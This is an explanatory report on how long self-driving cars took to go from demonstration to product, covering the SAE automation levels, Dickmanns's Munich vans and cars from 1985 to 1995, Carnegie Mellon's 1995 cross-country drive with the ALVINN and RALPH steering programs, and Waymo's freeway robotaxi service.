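# From highway demonstration to everyday product: how long self-driving cars took after the European trials begun in 1985 and the American drive of 1995

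## What counts as a demonstration, and what counts as a product?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which sensors and computers do some or all of the driving. In July 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh steered itself for 98% of a drive across the United States, but nobody could buy a highway ride in an American car with no driver until November 2025. Part of the reason for this thirty-year gap is that "self-driving" meant different things in 1995 and 2025.

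The engineering association SAE International publishes the field's standard vocabulary, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which advises against the term "self-driving". People use the term for a car with no driver present, a car whose occupant is not doing the driving, and a car in which a machine does any part of the driving. The minivan of 1995 was self-driving only in the last and weakest sense, while the taxis of 2025 were self-driving in all three.

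### Demonstration, product, mass adoption

A demonstration is a run, usually by the builders and under conditions they choose, that shows a machine can do a task at least once. Those conditions can be carefully arranged. Brooks (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, recalls helping to test a robot cart at Stanford in the summer of 1979. The team waited until midnight, when few other people were using the laboratory's mainframe computer, and laid out an indoor obstacle course. The cart took nine pictures, computed for fifteen minutes, drove one metre blind and began again. The test demonstrated that a machine could plan a path from camera images, but it provided no evidence about driving on streets.

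A product is something the public can buy or hire and use without its builders present. By this definition, the rides Uber gave in automated cars in Pittsburgh in 2016 were still demonstrations. They were by invitation only, and engineers monitored from the front seats, according to Nedelea in *The Self-Driving Car Story Started Earlier Than You Think*.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, moved from demonstration to product on highways in stages. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) reports millions of miles of freeway driving with a specialist on board, then announces employee-only freeway trips in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Because the passengers worked for the builder, these trips also count as demonstrations. The product came in November 2025, when Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*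 (2025) announced that the company was opening the service to the public around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Access was limited at first to what Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025) calls "certain paid riders".

Products can also be withdrawn. Waymo suspended its freeway rides in November 2026, after California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). This doesn't change the date when the rides were first sold, but anyone who wants to know when they became dependable needs a later date.

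Mass adoption is the stage at which a large share of possible users have the product. There is no agreed cut-off for "large", so any claim about mass adoption needs a stated threshold. A taxi service in a handful of cities falls far short of any reasonable threshold.

Finally, the gap is the number of years between a named demonstration and a named product event. The number is meaningless unless both are named. For example, two parents can correctly give different answers about how long their child took to learn to swim, because they are timing different periods. One says four months, counting from the first lesson to the first width of the pool. The other says six years, counting from that first width to the day the child could swim in the sea unsupervised.

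The same trick works on a larger scale with self-driving cars. The sale of driverless highway rides in November 2025 came thirty years after the American drive of July 1995, but only twenty-two months after Waymo announced the employee trips in January 2024. Both figures correctly measure the time from a demonstration to a product.

This report uses two starting dates. "1985" refers to the European work, in which the engineer Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues in Munich equipped a Mercedes van to drive by camera. They fitted out the van that year, but it did not drive on an autobahn until the summer of 1987, so a gap counted from 1985 includes about two years before the first highway run. "1995" refers to the Carnegie Mellon drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, not the trip one of Dickmanns's later cars made from Munich to Denmark and back a few months afterwards.

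### Steering, speed and the person in the driver's seat

Driving involves several tasks. Lateral control is steering, which keeps the car in its lane or moves it to another. Longitudinal control is the use of throttle and brake to control speed and the distance to the car ahead. A driver also has to notice and respond to what is happening on the road, plan manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signal to other people. SAE International calls all of this the "dynamic driving task". The term excludes choosing the destination and route, which the traveller still does even in a car with no driver.

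On the American drive of 1995, the computer only steered the minivan. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* notes that the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves. The famous 98% is therefore the share of the distance over which the computer steered, not 98% of the driving. In the German car, the computer controlled both steering and speed on its long trip, according to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on Dickmanns's own site.

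Both cars carried people who could take over. A safety driver is a person in a test vehicle who watches the road and takes over when needed. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) uses the formal name "in-vehicle fallback test driver", and Waymo calls its own "autonomous specialists". Kelety reports that Waymo is still running freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel while its paid freeway rides are suspended.

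In an intervention, a human takes over from the machine or corrects it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) recounts that fresh paving without lane markings, low sun and shadows all forced the researchers to take the wheel for a while on the American drive.

Interventions are hard to interpret. A safety driver who grabs the wheel may have prevented a crash or may only have been nervous, and a count of takeovers does not separate the two. The percentage of distance a car steered itself also doesn't show how often someone took over. *Back to the Future* (Crowe and Jochem, 2015) gives the exact figures for the American drive as 2,797 miles out of 2,849, which leaves 52 miles steered by hand. Those 52 miles could have been one long unmarked stretch or 52 separate takeovers of a mile each, about one every 55 miles. The difference hardly matters with a researcher in the driver's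 seat, but a car with nobody there would fail once in a week's driving in the first case and several times a day in the second.

### Who steers, who watches, who is the fallback

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The levels depend mostly on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who is the fallback, meaning who must act when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions its makers designed it for.

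| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System does both | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
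| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

Ordinary cruise control is Level 0 because it holds a set speed without responding to traffic. Automatic emergency braking is also Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep its distance from the car ahead, is Level 1. A system that combines this with continuous steering is Level 2.

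"Driver assistance" here means both Level 1 and Level 2, though SAE International reserves the name for Level 1. At both levels, the driver must keep watching the road. According to a United Nations regulation, Level 2 systems "support – but do not replace – a driver".

Between Levels 2 and 3, the job of watching the road passes from the human to the machine. In Level 3, or "eyes-off", driving, the person may look away but must take the wheel back on request. The system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request. The arrangement has an obvious weak point, which SAE International illustrates with a user who has fallen asleep but is still, by definition, the fallback.

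A Level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash, without help from anyone in the car, so a person in the driver's seat is a passenger.

"Driverless" means that no human in the car is responsible for driving, though a person elsewhere may still be involved. If a driverless taxi cannot find a way round unannounced roadworks, for example, the SAE definitions allow a person in a remote office to send it a new path, and the car is still driving itself as it follows that path. But if the car relies on the remote person to take over the driving when something goes wrong, its automated driving feature counts as Level 3, even if nobody is in the car.

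Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in having no built-in limits of place, weather or time of day. Waymo's taxis operate only in particular cities, so they are Level 4.

A level records what the makers designed the feature to do, so no test can establish it, and SAE International warns against reading the levels as marks out of five. A prototype that its makers intend for Level 4 remains Level 4 even with a safety driver supervising every mile, so the label on a test car doesn't show how well it drives. The scheme also dates only from 2014, so it can be applied only loosely to 1995. But we can still compare the work left to the humans, who had the duties of a Level 1 driver in the American minivan and those of a Level 2 driver in the German car.

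### Operating conditions

Most of the difficulty is in the last column of the table, where it is easy to miss. Operating conditions, known in the trade as the "operational design domain", are the roads, speeds and weather for which a system is designed. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another feature might work only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

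Driverless transport is old if the conditions are narrow enough. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed courses have operated at Level 4 for decades. Physical barriers keep everything else off the route, so the shuttles have little to detect. Brooks makes a similar point about the driverless trains of Toulouse and Tokyo, which run on separate tracks from ordinary trains. A Level 3 car that can drive on an open road, in mixed traffic and rain, is much harder to build than a Level 4 shuttle for an enclosed course.

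A fair description of a self-driving system needs both its level of automation and its operating conditions, and a fair measure of the time between two systems needs both for each. The thirty-year gap between the minivan of 1995 and the taxis of 2025 does badly by this standard. The minivan crossed most of a continent without the detailed digital maps that later cars relied on, while the taxis used freeways in three metropolitan regions. The minivan had the greater geographical reach, but it automated only the steering, and two people on board did everything else.

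A product's limits do not always reflect the limits of its technology, either. SAE International notes that a company may restrict where its cars run for reasons of revenue or risk. A product can therefore appear later than the technology would have allowed, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much later.

### Why highways came first, and why they are unforgiving

The early researchers had good reason to start on highways. A highway has no crossing traffic and normally no pedestrians. All traffic on a carriageway moves in the same direction, curves are gentle, and painted lines show where the car should be. This reduces steering to finding the lane and staying in it, which is a simpler task for a camera and a slow computer.

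Driverless taxis reached the public in the opposite order, on city streets before highways. Waymo's taxis stayed on urban and suburban roads until November 2025, Axios reported, even though city streets are full of complications that highways lack. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, has called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human backup.

Speed is the main reason. According to *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, an article from the French technology site Clubic, a touch of the brakes is often enough to get out of a confusing situation at 15 to 40 km/h, but not at around 100 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a hard deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 55 metres from 100 km/h. Remote staff are also less useful, because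 a car at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in the ten seconds a person might take to look at the picture and answer.

On the 1995 American drive, a researcher in the driver's seat was the backup. A driverless car has to stop safely by itself, which is harder on a highway than in a city. A robotaxi that cannot work out what to do in a city can usually stop where it is, which causes annoyance and a queue. A stopped car in a live highway lane is a hazard, so the car must be able to leave the traffic first. SAE International's example of a Level 4 freeway feature does this after a failure. Waymo's cars carry two onboard computers for the same purpose. According to *Waymo is hitting the highway*, the company's engineers have simulated a total loss of power to one computer, after which the other must keep control of the car as far as the nearest exit.

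## What did the European test vehicles do between 1985 and 1995?

Between 1985 and 1995, engineers in Munich took camera-steered driving from an empty test area to ordinary motorway traffic. Ernst Dickmanns, who came from aerospace, led the work at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, the university of the German armed forces. Most of the detailed figures come from his own papers rather than independent sources, though he is frank about what went wrong.

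### Which year was the first?

Popular accounts date the first European self-driving vehicle from the early 1980s to 1987, and Dickmanns has added to the confusion. *Meet the early pioneers who shaped the future of today's self-driving cars* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2026) quotes him as saying both that he put a self-driving car on the road in the early 1980s and that his team first ran the controls in real time in 1986.

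His written accounts are more exact. The group began with a simulator, in which a camera was pointed at a computer-drawn road on a screen. In *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, a review of his own research, Dickmanns (2015) writes that good results with the simulator led the group to buy a five-tonne Mercedes van in 1984. The van was ready for its first tests in 1985. The group named it VaMoRs, from the German for "experimental vehicle for autonomous mobility and computer vision". They showed it to Daimler-Benz on a skidpan in December 1986 and drove it on an autobahn in the spring and summer of 1987.

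The "first" year therefore depends on whether a writer counts from when the vehicle was bought, equipped, shown to outsiders or first driven at highway speed. Dickmanns (2002), in *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade*, treats 1987 as the first milestone. That year is also the best starting point for comparing the test vehicles with highway products.

A Japanese team under S. Tsugawa had a car steering by camera in the 1970s, before the European trials began in 1985. It followed guide rails for a short distance at about 10 km/h.

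### A skidpan and an unopened road

The 1986 demonstration was for Daimler-Benz's research director, who had to approve a joint project with the university and wanted to see the van drive first. *Skidpan demo to Daimler-Benz AG in 1986*, a page on Dickmanns's site, describes the course. The van accelerated along a painted line to about 36 km/h, then circled along the border between light concrete and dark basalt. The team left a slight kink where the line met the circle to see what the vision system would do.

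The computer controlled both speed and steering. Dickmanns reports that it slowed the van to about 25 km/h on the circle to keep sideways acceleration down to 1 metre per second squared, which is gentle enough for passengers.

The team got access to an autobahn by luck. The head of the regional motorway authority heard about the project and offered a new stretch near Dingolfing, in Bavaria, that was more than 20 km long and still closed to the public because a bridge was behind schedule. The surface was finished, but some lane markings were missing. Dickmanns's colleague A. Zapp and a small team raised the van's speed there to 96 km/h, the fastest its engine allowed. Rival vehicles were at most a tenth as fast, according to *Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, another page on the site.

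The same page calls the stretch "obstacle-free". The van had to find the road, stay on it and control its speed, but it had no other traffic to deal with.

### How the 4-D approach worked

A computer that drives by camera has to work out distances and angles from a flat picture before the picture is out of date. In the mid-1980s most research groups analysed each image from scratch, which took their computers many seconds or even minutes. Dickmanns set a limit of about a tenth of a second per image. At 36 km/h a vehicle moves only one metre in that time, so each image looks much like the one before.

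He called his method the 4-D approach, after the three dimensions of space plus time. The computer keeps a running description of the road and the vehicle, and uses each new image only to correct that description. On the van, one cycle took 80 milliseconds:

1. The computer starts from its current estimates of where the van is in the lane, which way it is pointing and how the road ahead bends.
2. It moves these estimates forward by one cycle, using the van's speed and steering angle.
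3. It calculates where the edges of the road and the lane markings should appear in the next image.
4. It searches for those edges only in small windows, each 32 by 32 pixels, around the expected places.
5. It uses the difference between the expected and actual positions, called the prediction error, to correct the estimates.

The description of the road was very compact. Curvature is one divided by the radius of a bend, so a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres has a curvature of 0.001 per metre. On flat ground the computer needed only two numbers, the curvature at the van (C₀) and the rate at which curvature changes along the road (C₁). The curvature at a distance *l* ahead is then

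C(*l*) = C₀ + C₁ × *l*

If C₀ is 0.001 and C₁ is 0.00001, the curvature 50 metres ahead is 0.0015, a bend with a radius of about 670 metres. German engineers lay out high-speed roads as sequences of such curves, known as clothoids, so the formula fitted the roads well.

The correction in step 5 is a version of the Kalman filter, a standard tool of control engineering since the 1960s. For a single quantity, the rule is

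new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

where K, the gain, is a number between 0 and 1. It equals P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the measurement's error. If the measurement is poor, K is small and the estimate barely moves.

Here is one cycle with made-up numbers. The computer estimates that the van is 28 cm to the right of the lane's centre, travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and pointing 0.01 radians, or about half a degree, to the right. In 80 milliseconds the van will travel 2 metres forward and drift another 2 cm to the right, so the computer predicts that it will be 30 cm from the centre. If that is correct, a certain lane marking should appear in column 140 of the image. The computer searches a window around that column and finds the marking in column 138. At that distance one pixel covers 5 cm of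 road, so the van appears to be 10 cm further right than predicted, at 40 cm.

Suppose the prediction is typically wrong by 10 cm and the measurement by 20 cm. The variances are 0.01 and 0.04 square metres, so K is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. The new estimate is 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 32 cm, and its typical error falls from 10 cm to about 9 cm. The computer can now discard the image, because it needs only these few numbers for the next cycle. The real filter corrected position, heading and curvature together, using matrices in place of single numbers.

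The filter also estimates speeds without comparing two images. If the marking keeps appearing left of its expected position, the van must be drifting right faster than the computer assumed, and the filter corrects the heading. Calculating speed by subtracting one measured position from the next would be far less accurate. If two positions measured 80 milliseconds apart are each wrong by 5 cm in opposite directions, the sideways speed is wrong by 1.25 metres per second.

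This approach suited the processors of the 1980s. One window contained 1,024 pixels, less than 3% of the 320-by-120-pixel image that the van's computer worked from. The computer's Intel 8086 chips could extract only a few edges per cycle, but that was enough when the predictions were good. According to a 1992 conference paper by the Munich group (*XVIIth ISPRS Congress, Part B5*), a set of these chips plus one ordinary PC sufficed for the 96 km/h runs.

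In his 1997 paper *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*, Dickmanns estimated that using predictions to guide the image search made the search ten to a hundred times more efficient. He also estimated that processors became ten times faster every four to five years. By those figures, the method's gain equalled roughly four to ten years of hardware progress, which helps explain how a van could steer itself at highway speed as early as 1987.

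However, the programmers had to tell the computer in advance what it would be looking at. Two curvature numbers describe an autobahn well but are a poor description of a junction or a building site. Dickmanns (2024), in *Evolution of the "4-D Approach" to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles*, concedes that the method has not found general acceptance and that researchers now favour convolutional neural networks, which learn to recognise things from examples.

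### From an empty road to a shared one

The autobahn runs changed the plans of PROMETHEUS, a much larger research programme run by European car makers and universities from 1987 to 1994. More than a dozen car makers and about five times as many universities took part. Daimler-Benz had proposed that cars steer by the electromagnetic fields of cables buried in each lane. Dickmanns objected that this would tie cars to their lanes as rails tie trains, while a car with a camera could follow the lane markings that human drivers already used and also detect obstacles. The programme dropped the cables and adopted cameras.

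Detecting objects on the road proved much harder than following the road. In 1988, a year after the van reached 96 km/h, the group and Daimler-Benz demonstrated an automatic stop from 40 km/h in front of a stationary object the size of a dustbin.

The second part of Dickmanns's *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (2015) describes a 1991 demonstration in Turin, where the PROMETHEUS partners showed their intermediate results at a Fiat test site. Daimler-Benz brought VITA, a seven-tonne van with a copy of the Munich vision system. VITA kept to its lane and followed a car at up to 60 km/h, leaving a larger gap at higher speeds and stopping when the car stopped.

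VITA had no radar or laser to measure the gap to the car ahead. A single image from one camera is not enough to calculate distance, since a small car nearby and a large one far away can look the same. But as the van moved, the image of the car ahead grew or shrank. The filter could calculate the distance from these changes over time and the van's own movement, measured from its wheels.

Senior managers in the car industry had gone along with computer vision as a way to assist drivers, but they did not accept autonomous driving as a goal of PROMETHEUS until Turin, four years into the programme.

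VaMoRs belonged to a military university and carried a military number plate, so it needed no permit from the civil authorities to drive on public roads. The officer who licensed military vehicles watched the project for six years before agreeing, in 1992, to let the van drive itself on German public roads. He required a safety crew and did not allow anyone to test the van alone. Dickmanns believes it was the first vehicle in the world allowed to drive itself in any kind of traffic. By then it could also drive on minor, unsurfaced roads at up to 50 km/h.

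### Paris, October 1994

For the final demonstration, Daimler-Benz wanted cars that could carry guests. The company (with VITA-2) and the university (with VaMP) each used a second-hand Mercedes 500 SEL, a large saloon they had bought for the project. Each car had four small cameras, a wide-angle and a telephoto lens facing in each direction, and VITA-2 had fourteen more in stereo pairs. VaMP's computer contained up to 60 transputers, European microprocessors with built-in links for passing data to their neighbours. The vision system still cost more than the car.

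According to *Sedan car VaMP 1993*, VaMP needed a safety driver, who was "always in charge", and a computer operator in the back, which left one seat for a guest.

The two cars drove in normal traffic on the three-lane Autoroute 1 near Charles de Gaulle airport, at up to 130 km/h, the French speed limit. They held their lanes, followed other vehicles and changed lanes to overtake. VaMP could track up to ten vehicles at once, five ahead and five behind. The most distinctive sign of another vehicle was the dark patch underneath it. Dickmanns puts the distance the cars drove themselves around Paris at well over 1,000 km, though in his 2002 paper he writes of thousands of kilometres.

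In one recorded manoeuvre, VaMP was following a bus in the right-hand lane. The rear cameras showed that the next lane was free, so the computer requested a lane change. The safety driver checked and switched on the indicator, the agreed sign of consent, and the car began to pull out and accelerate. At that moment the bus pulled out as well. The car completed its lane change, eased off the throttle and followed the bus in the middle lane. It then requested a second change, overtook the bus in the left-hand lane and, after another request, moved back to the right.

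Even if nobody touched the wheel, a human checked every lane change before it began, so it is misleading to write, as Roos does in an article for the History website, that the cars managed all this "without a single human intervention". Dickmanns writes that the manoeuvres worked only in favourable light and surroundings.

The cameras' range, which Dickmanns put at about 100 metres in his 1997 paper, was another limit. At a hard deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 93 metres to stop from 130 km/h, so the computer would have had about a fifth of a second to react to a stationary obstacle. The short range matters less when the vehicle ahead is moving at a similar speed, as it usually is on a motorway.

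### Munich to Odense, November 1995

A year later the group drove VaMP from Munich to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark. The trip was mainly meant to collect statistics on the system's performance over a long distance, but it was also partly a reply to the American drive that summer. *Results on visual road recognition for road vehicle guidance* (Behringer and Maurer, 1996), a paper by two members of the group, describes it as a return trip with more than 1,600 km of autonomous driving.

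Since the Paris drive, the group had replaced many of the car's transputers with PowerPC chips, which were about ten times as powerful, and the computer now processed 25 images a second instead of 12.5. But the new system used only the forward-facing cameras, so the computer could no longer tell whether a faster car was coming up from behind. On the way to Odense the safety driver therefore had to decide when to change lanes, whereas in Paris the computer had proposed each change and the human had approved it. The computer still carried out the manoeuvre itself, which it did more than 400 times on the trip.

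The computer handled both steering and speed for about 95% of the distance over which the team tried to use it. If the computer drove 1,600 km, humans drove the remaining 85 km or so. The 1997 paper gives 1,600 km as the length of the trip, which would mean the computer drove about 1,520 km, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

*Long distance drive VaMP 1995* lists five uninterrupted stretches of more than 100 km, the longest about 160 km. The car rarely strayed more than 20 cm from the centre of its lane, which Dickmanns considers at least as good as a typical human driver's lane keeping.

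Some accounts put the average distance between system resets at about 9 km. Dickmanns's review instead describes the spread of distances, which is more informative. An average of 9 km over 1,600 km implies nearly 180 stretches. The five longest account for at least 560 km, so the others would average only about 6 km. The computer could often restart itself after a failure without the driver's help, so human interventions must have been further apart than resets, but it is not clear by how much.

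Many of the shortest stretches came at roadworks, where German road crews lay temporary yellow markings that override the permanent white ones. VaMP's cameras were black and white, so the system could not distinguish the two sets and shut down. Restarting it did not help while both sets were in view, so the safety driver had to steer until the roadworks ended.

Cars that cut in close to VaMP were also a problem because they entered the cameras' field of view too late, and the single-camera method needed several images to reach a stable estimate of their distance.

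The car usually drove at 80 to 130 km/h, but it reached about 180 km/h on an open stretch in the north German plain. According to the speed log for this part of the trip, the car braked by itself from 120 to 60 km/h behind a truck, and the safety driver then raised the target speed to 160 km/h and later to 170 and 180. About a minute after the braking, the driver briefly took over. Dickmanns suggests that the driver may not have trusted the vision system's range.

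If so, the driver had good reason, because a car decelerating at 7 metres per second squared needs about 180 metres to stop from 180 km/h, and the cameras covered only about 100 metres. The team knew this and had assigned the safety driver to watch for distant obstacles at top speed. The 180 km/h is therefore a record for automatic steering and speed control with a human lookout.

### What the team wanted to fix

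By 1997 VaMoRs and VaMP had driven about 10,000 km under full computer control, roughly what one European motorist drives in a year. Dickmanns considered city traffic still out of reach because the scenes were too complex for the computers of the day. He wrote in 2002 that even on motorways, the mid-1990s equipment had not recognized other vehicles reliably enough in varying light and weather for a product.

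After the Odense trip, the team named six things that the next system would need:

- a wider field of view close to the car
- stereo vision at short range, to measure distances directly
- a stronger telephoto lens, to find obstacles earlier at high speed
- more robust detection of edges, together with corners and whole regions of the image
- colour, to tell yellow markings from white ones and to read traffic signs
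- the ability to judge the quality of its own results and detect its own errors

Some of these needed only better equipment. For the telephoto view, Dickmanns wanted a camera whose pixels would each cover 5 cm of road at 250 to 300 metres. The lens would magnify every jolt of the car, so the camera would also need stabilising.

The team considered error detection the most important item on the list and wanted checks at every stage, from finding an edge in the image to deciding on a manoeuvre. A system that mistakes an old white line for the edge of its lane may steer smoothly and accurately along the wrong path, and its small deviations from the supposed lane centre will look like good driving. On the road to Odense, the safety driver had to notice such errors.

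## What did the American cross-country drive of 1995 do?

The American drive tested only whether a computer using a camera could keep a car in its lane, over 2,849 miles driven mostly on highways. Dean Pomerleau, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student there, made the trip in a minivan called Navlab 5, using a steering program that was only a few months old.

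### The Navlab vehicles

The Navlab project began in 1984 and produced eleven generations of vehicles, according to *Carnegie Mellon's College of Engineering Marks 30th Birthday of Self-driving Car Technology*. Dickmanns (2002) recalls that the American and German researchers learned of each other's work only in 1985. By his account, the Germans approached the problem as control engineers and used general-purpose microprocessors, while the Americans came from computer science and artificial intelligence and put more effort into special computers and software.

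Navlab 1, an early American self-driving van converted from a Chevrolet in 1986, carried five racks of equipment, including a supercomputer. Its software could not drive it at its top speed of 20 mph until the late 1980s. Navlab 2, an army Humvee converted in 1990, reached 70 mph on roads. Navlab 5, a 1990 Pontiac Trans Sport, used one portable computer, which ran off the cigarette lighter and was roughly equal to a PC with a 66 MHz Intel 486 chip. These details come from *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Countermeasures Using IVHS Countermeasures* (Pomerleau, Kumar and colleagues, 1995), a report for the US government's road-safety agency.

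### ALVINN, which learned from a human driver

Before 1995, Pomerleau's main steering program was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units.

ALVINN shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and fed the 960 values to four intermediate units. These fed 30 output units, each representing a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. Several neighbouring outputs usually responded at once, so the computer steered by the centre of the group, which gave it finer control than 30 fixed positions would. The network had only 3,960 connections.

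To train the network, a person drove while the computer recorded each image and the steering wheel's position. The computer then adjusted the network's connections until its output matched the person's steering. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that this took under five minutes. By 1995 it took about two.

A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau solved this by shifting and rotating the images in software so that the vehicle appeared out of position, then calculating the correct steering for each altered image. In one test, this method turned five images into 300 training examples.

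ALVINN worked well on a road it had learned. It once steered for 90 consecutive miles at up to 70 mph, and in simulated fog its steering error barely rose until visibility fell below about 400 metres. But when the road changed, such as to a different pattern of lane markings, ALVINN needed retraining. This took two minutes, in which a car at 55 mph covers almost two miles, and the human had to steer correctly throughout. ALVINN therefore couldn't serve as the safety device for drowsy drivers that the government was paying for. A library of already trained networks solved only part of the problem.

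Late in 1994, Pomerleau thought of another method while driving through a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains. Crowe and Jochem recount that he dropped ALVINN at once and by the following spring had a replacement that performed as well on local roads. ALVINN was too small a network to learn every road in advance, which helps explain why he abandoned neural networks, though researchers now favour them for this kind of work.

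### How RALPH turned an image into a steering command

The replacement was RALPH, the "Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler". *RALPH* (Pomerleau, 1995) divides steering into three steps: sample the image, find the road's curvature, and find how far the vehicle is from the centre of its lane. Pomerleau's patent application filed that July, *System and method for estimating lateral position*, gives the details.

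This example uses made-up numbers to work through one image. The minivan is travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) on a right-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, 30 cm to the right of the lane's centre. The computer is given neither the radius nor the 30 cm offset.

The computer first selects a strip of road 7 metres wide, about twice the width of a lane. The strip starts about 20 metres ahead of the vehicle and ends where the vehicle will be in 2.5 seconds, here about 60 metres ahead. The strip appears as a trapezoid in the camera image because distant road looks narrower. The computer averages blocks of pixels to turn the trapezoid into a small rectangular picture of 30 rows and 32 columns. Each column covers about 22 cm of road at every distance, so lane markings that converge in the camera image appear parallel, as they would from above.

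The markings still curve, and the computer finds the curvature by trial and error. At a distance *d* ahead, a bend of radius *r* displaces the road sideways by about

*d*² / (2*r*)

The bend in the example shifts the road sideways by 20 cm at 20 metres (about one column) and 1.8 metres at 60 metres (about eight columns). The computer typically tests nine curvatures: the one that worked best on the previous image and four on either side of it. For each, it slides every row of the picture back by the distance that bend would have shifted it, and the correct curvature leaves the markings upright.

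To find the straightest picture, the computer adds up the brightness in each column. Suppose white counts as 1, dark road counts as 0, and the picture contains one white line, one column wide. If the line is upright, its column adds up to 30 and the columns beside it to 0. If a wrong guess leaves the line slanting evenly across ten columns, each of them adds up to 3. The computer then scores each picture by adding the five largest differences between neighbouring columns, which gives 60 for the upright line and 6 for the slanting one. It chooses the candidate with the highest score, which here has a radius of 1,000 metres.

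The winning picture's 32 column totals form a profile of the road, with peaks at the lane markings and perhaps a dip at the oil stain down the middle. The computer also stores a template, which is the profile the road should produce when the vehicle is centred. It slides the new profile sideways in 1 cm steps to find the best match. In the example, the best match comes when the profile moves 30 cm to the right. The road therefore appears 30 cm too far left in the image, which means the minivan is 30 cm too far right.

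The computer then combines the two results. According to Pomerleau and colleagues, RALPH calculates an arc that will bring the vehicle to the centre of the lane after a set time, typically 1.5 seconds. In that time the minivan travels 37.5 metres. The bend puts the lane's centre 70 cm to the right at that distance, but the minivan is already 30 cm too far right, so it needs to move only 40 cm, which takes an arc with a radius of about 1,750 metres. The motor therefore turns the wheel to the right, but less than the bend requires, and the minivan drifts back towards the centre.

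RALPH's three steps do not require painted lines and work with any feature that runs along the road, including the edge of the asphalt, ruts and tyre tracks in snow. Dickmanns's programmers, by contrast, had to specify in advance which edges to look for. But his system could follow other vehicles, which RALPH's three steps do not detect.

RALPH also solved the retraining problem, because adapting to a new road meant replacing only the 32 numbers of the template. The computer could make a new template in under a tenth of a second. In normal driving, it blended 1% of each new profile into the current template to follow slow changes such as the movement of the sun. It also kept a second template for the road far ahead and blended in 25% of each new profile, so a new surface would account for 90% of this template after eight images. When the vehicle reached the new surface and the current template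 stopped matching, the computer switched to the second one.

### From Pittsburgh to San Diego

Pomerleau and Jochem left on 23 July 1995 and reached San Diego on 31 July. In some accounts, including Jochem's own, the trip starts in Washington, DC, but the mileage is within a mile of that in other accounts.

The team built the system in about four months for under $20,000. Companies donated the computer, the satellite receiver and the gyroscope in exchange for stickers on the van, and the researchers sold T-shirts for $10 to help pay for food and hotels. The satellite receiver measured only the van's speed because accurate positioning was expensive.

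The researchers worked the pedals because automatic throttle control was still future work. The steering motor came from a retired robot arm. The team chose a weak motor so that the person in the driver's seat could easily overpower it.

RALPH coped with some very poor roads. On fresh paving in daylight, it followed the edge of the asphalt. In rain, it followed the tracks the car in front left on the wet surface. At some construction sites west of the Rockies, where the road was only packed gravel, it used the contrast with the loose gravel at the sides. On California's freeways, where the reflectors were almost invisible by day, it followed the strip of oil stains along the middle of the lane.

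Fresh paving at night was much harder because the camera could no longer see the edge. The system also sometimes failed in low sun and deep shadow, partly because the camera could not capture very bright and very dark areas in the same image. City traffic caused the most trouble because other vehicles hid whatever markings there were.

The problem with low sun had barely shown up in laboratory tests. On videotapes of stretches of four to nine miles, RALPH's estimate of the lane's centre differed from a person's by an average of 13 cm, and driving towards the rising sun on a rural road increased the difference by only about 2 cm. The tapes were probably too short to include the worst glare that a driver meets in a week.

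### What the 98.2% measures

Pomerleau and colleagues, in a report dated a few weeks after the drive, define the famous figure as RALPH's "availability", the share of the trip on which RALPH was tracking the road correctly. Crowe and Jochem instead give it the usual reading, that people steered for only 52 miles.

The researchers assumed that the driver always steered correctly, so they counted RALPH as wrong whenever its steering would have produced a sideways acceleration that differed from the driver's by 0.04 g or more. That is about 0.4 metres per second squared, enough to put the two paths 20 cm apart after one second and 80 cm after two.

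The two definitions usually give the same answer, because RALPH's steering matches the car's when the motor is turning the wheel and nobody resists. They can differ when a person is steering. For example, if a researcher drove by hand through a town and RALPH's suggestions happened to match, those miles would count towards the 98.2%. The 52 miles are therefore the distance over which RALPH failed to track the road, and people may have steered for more miles than that.

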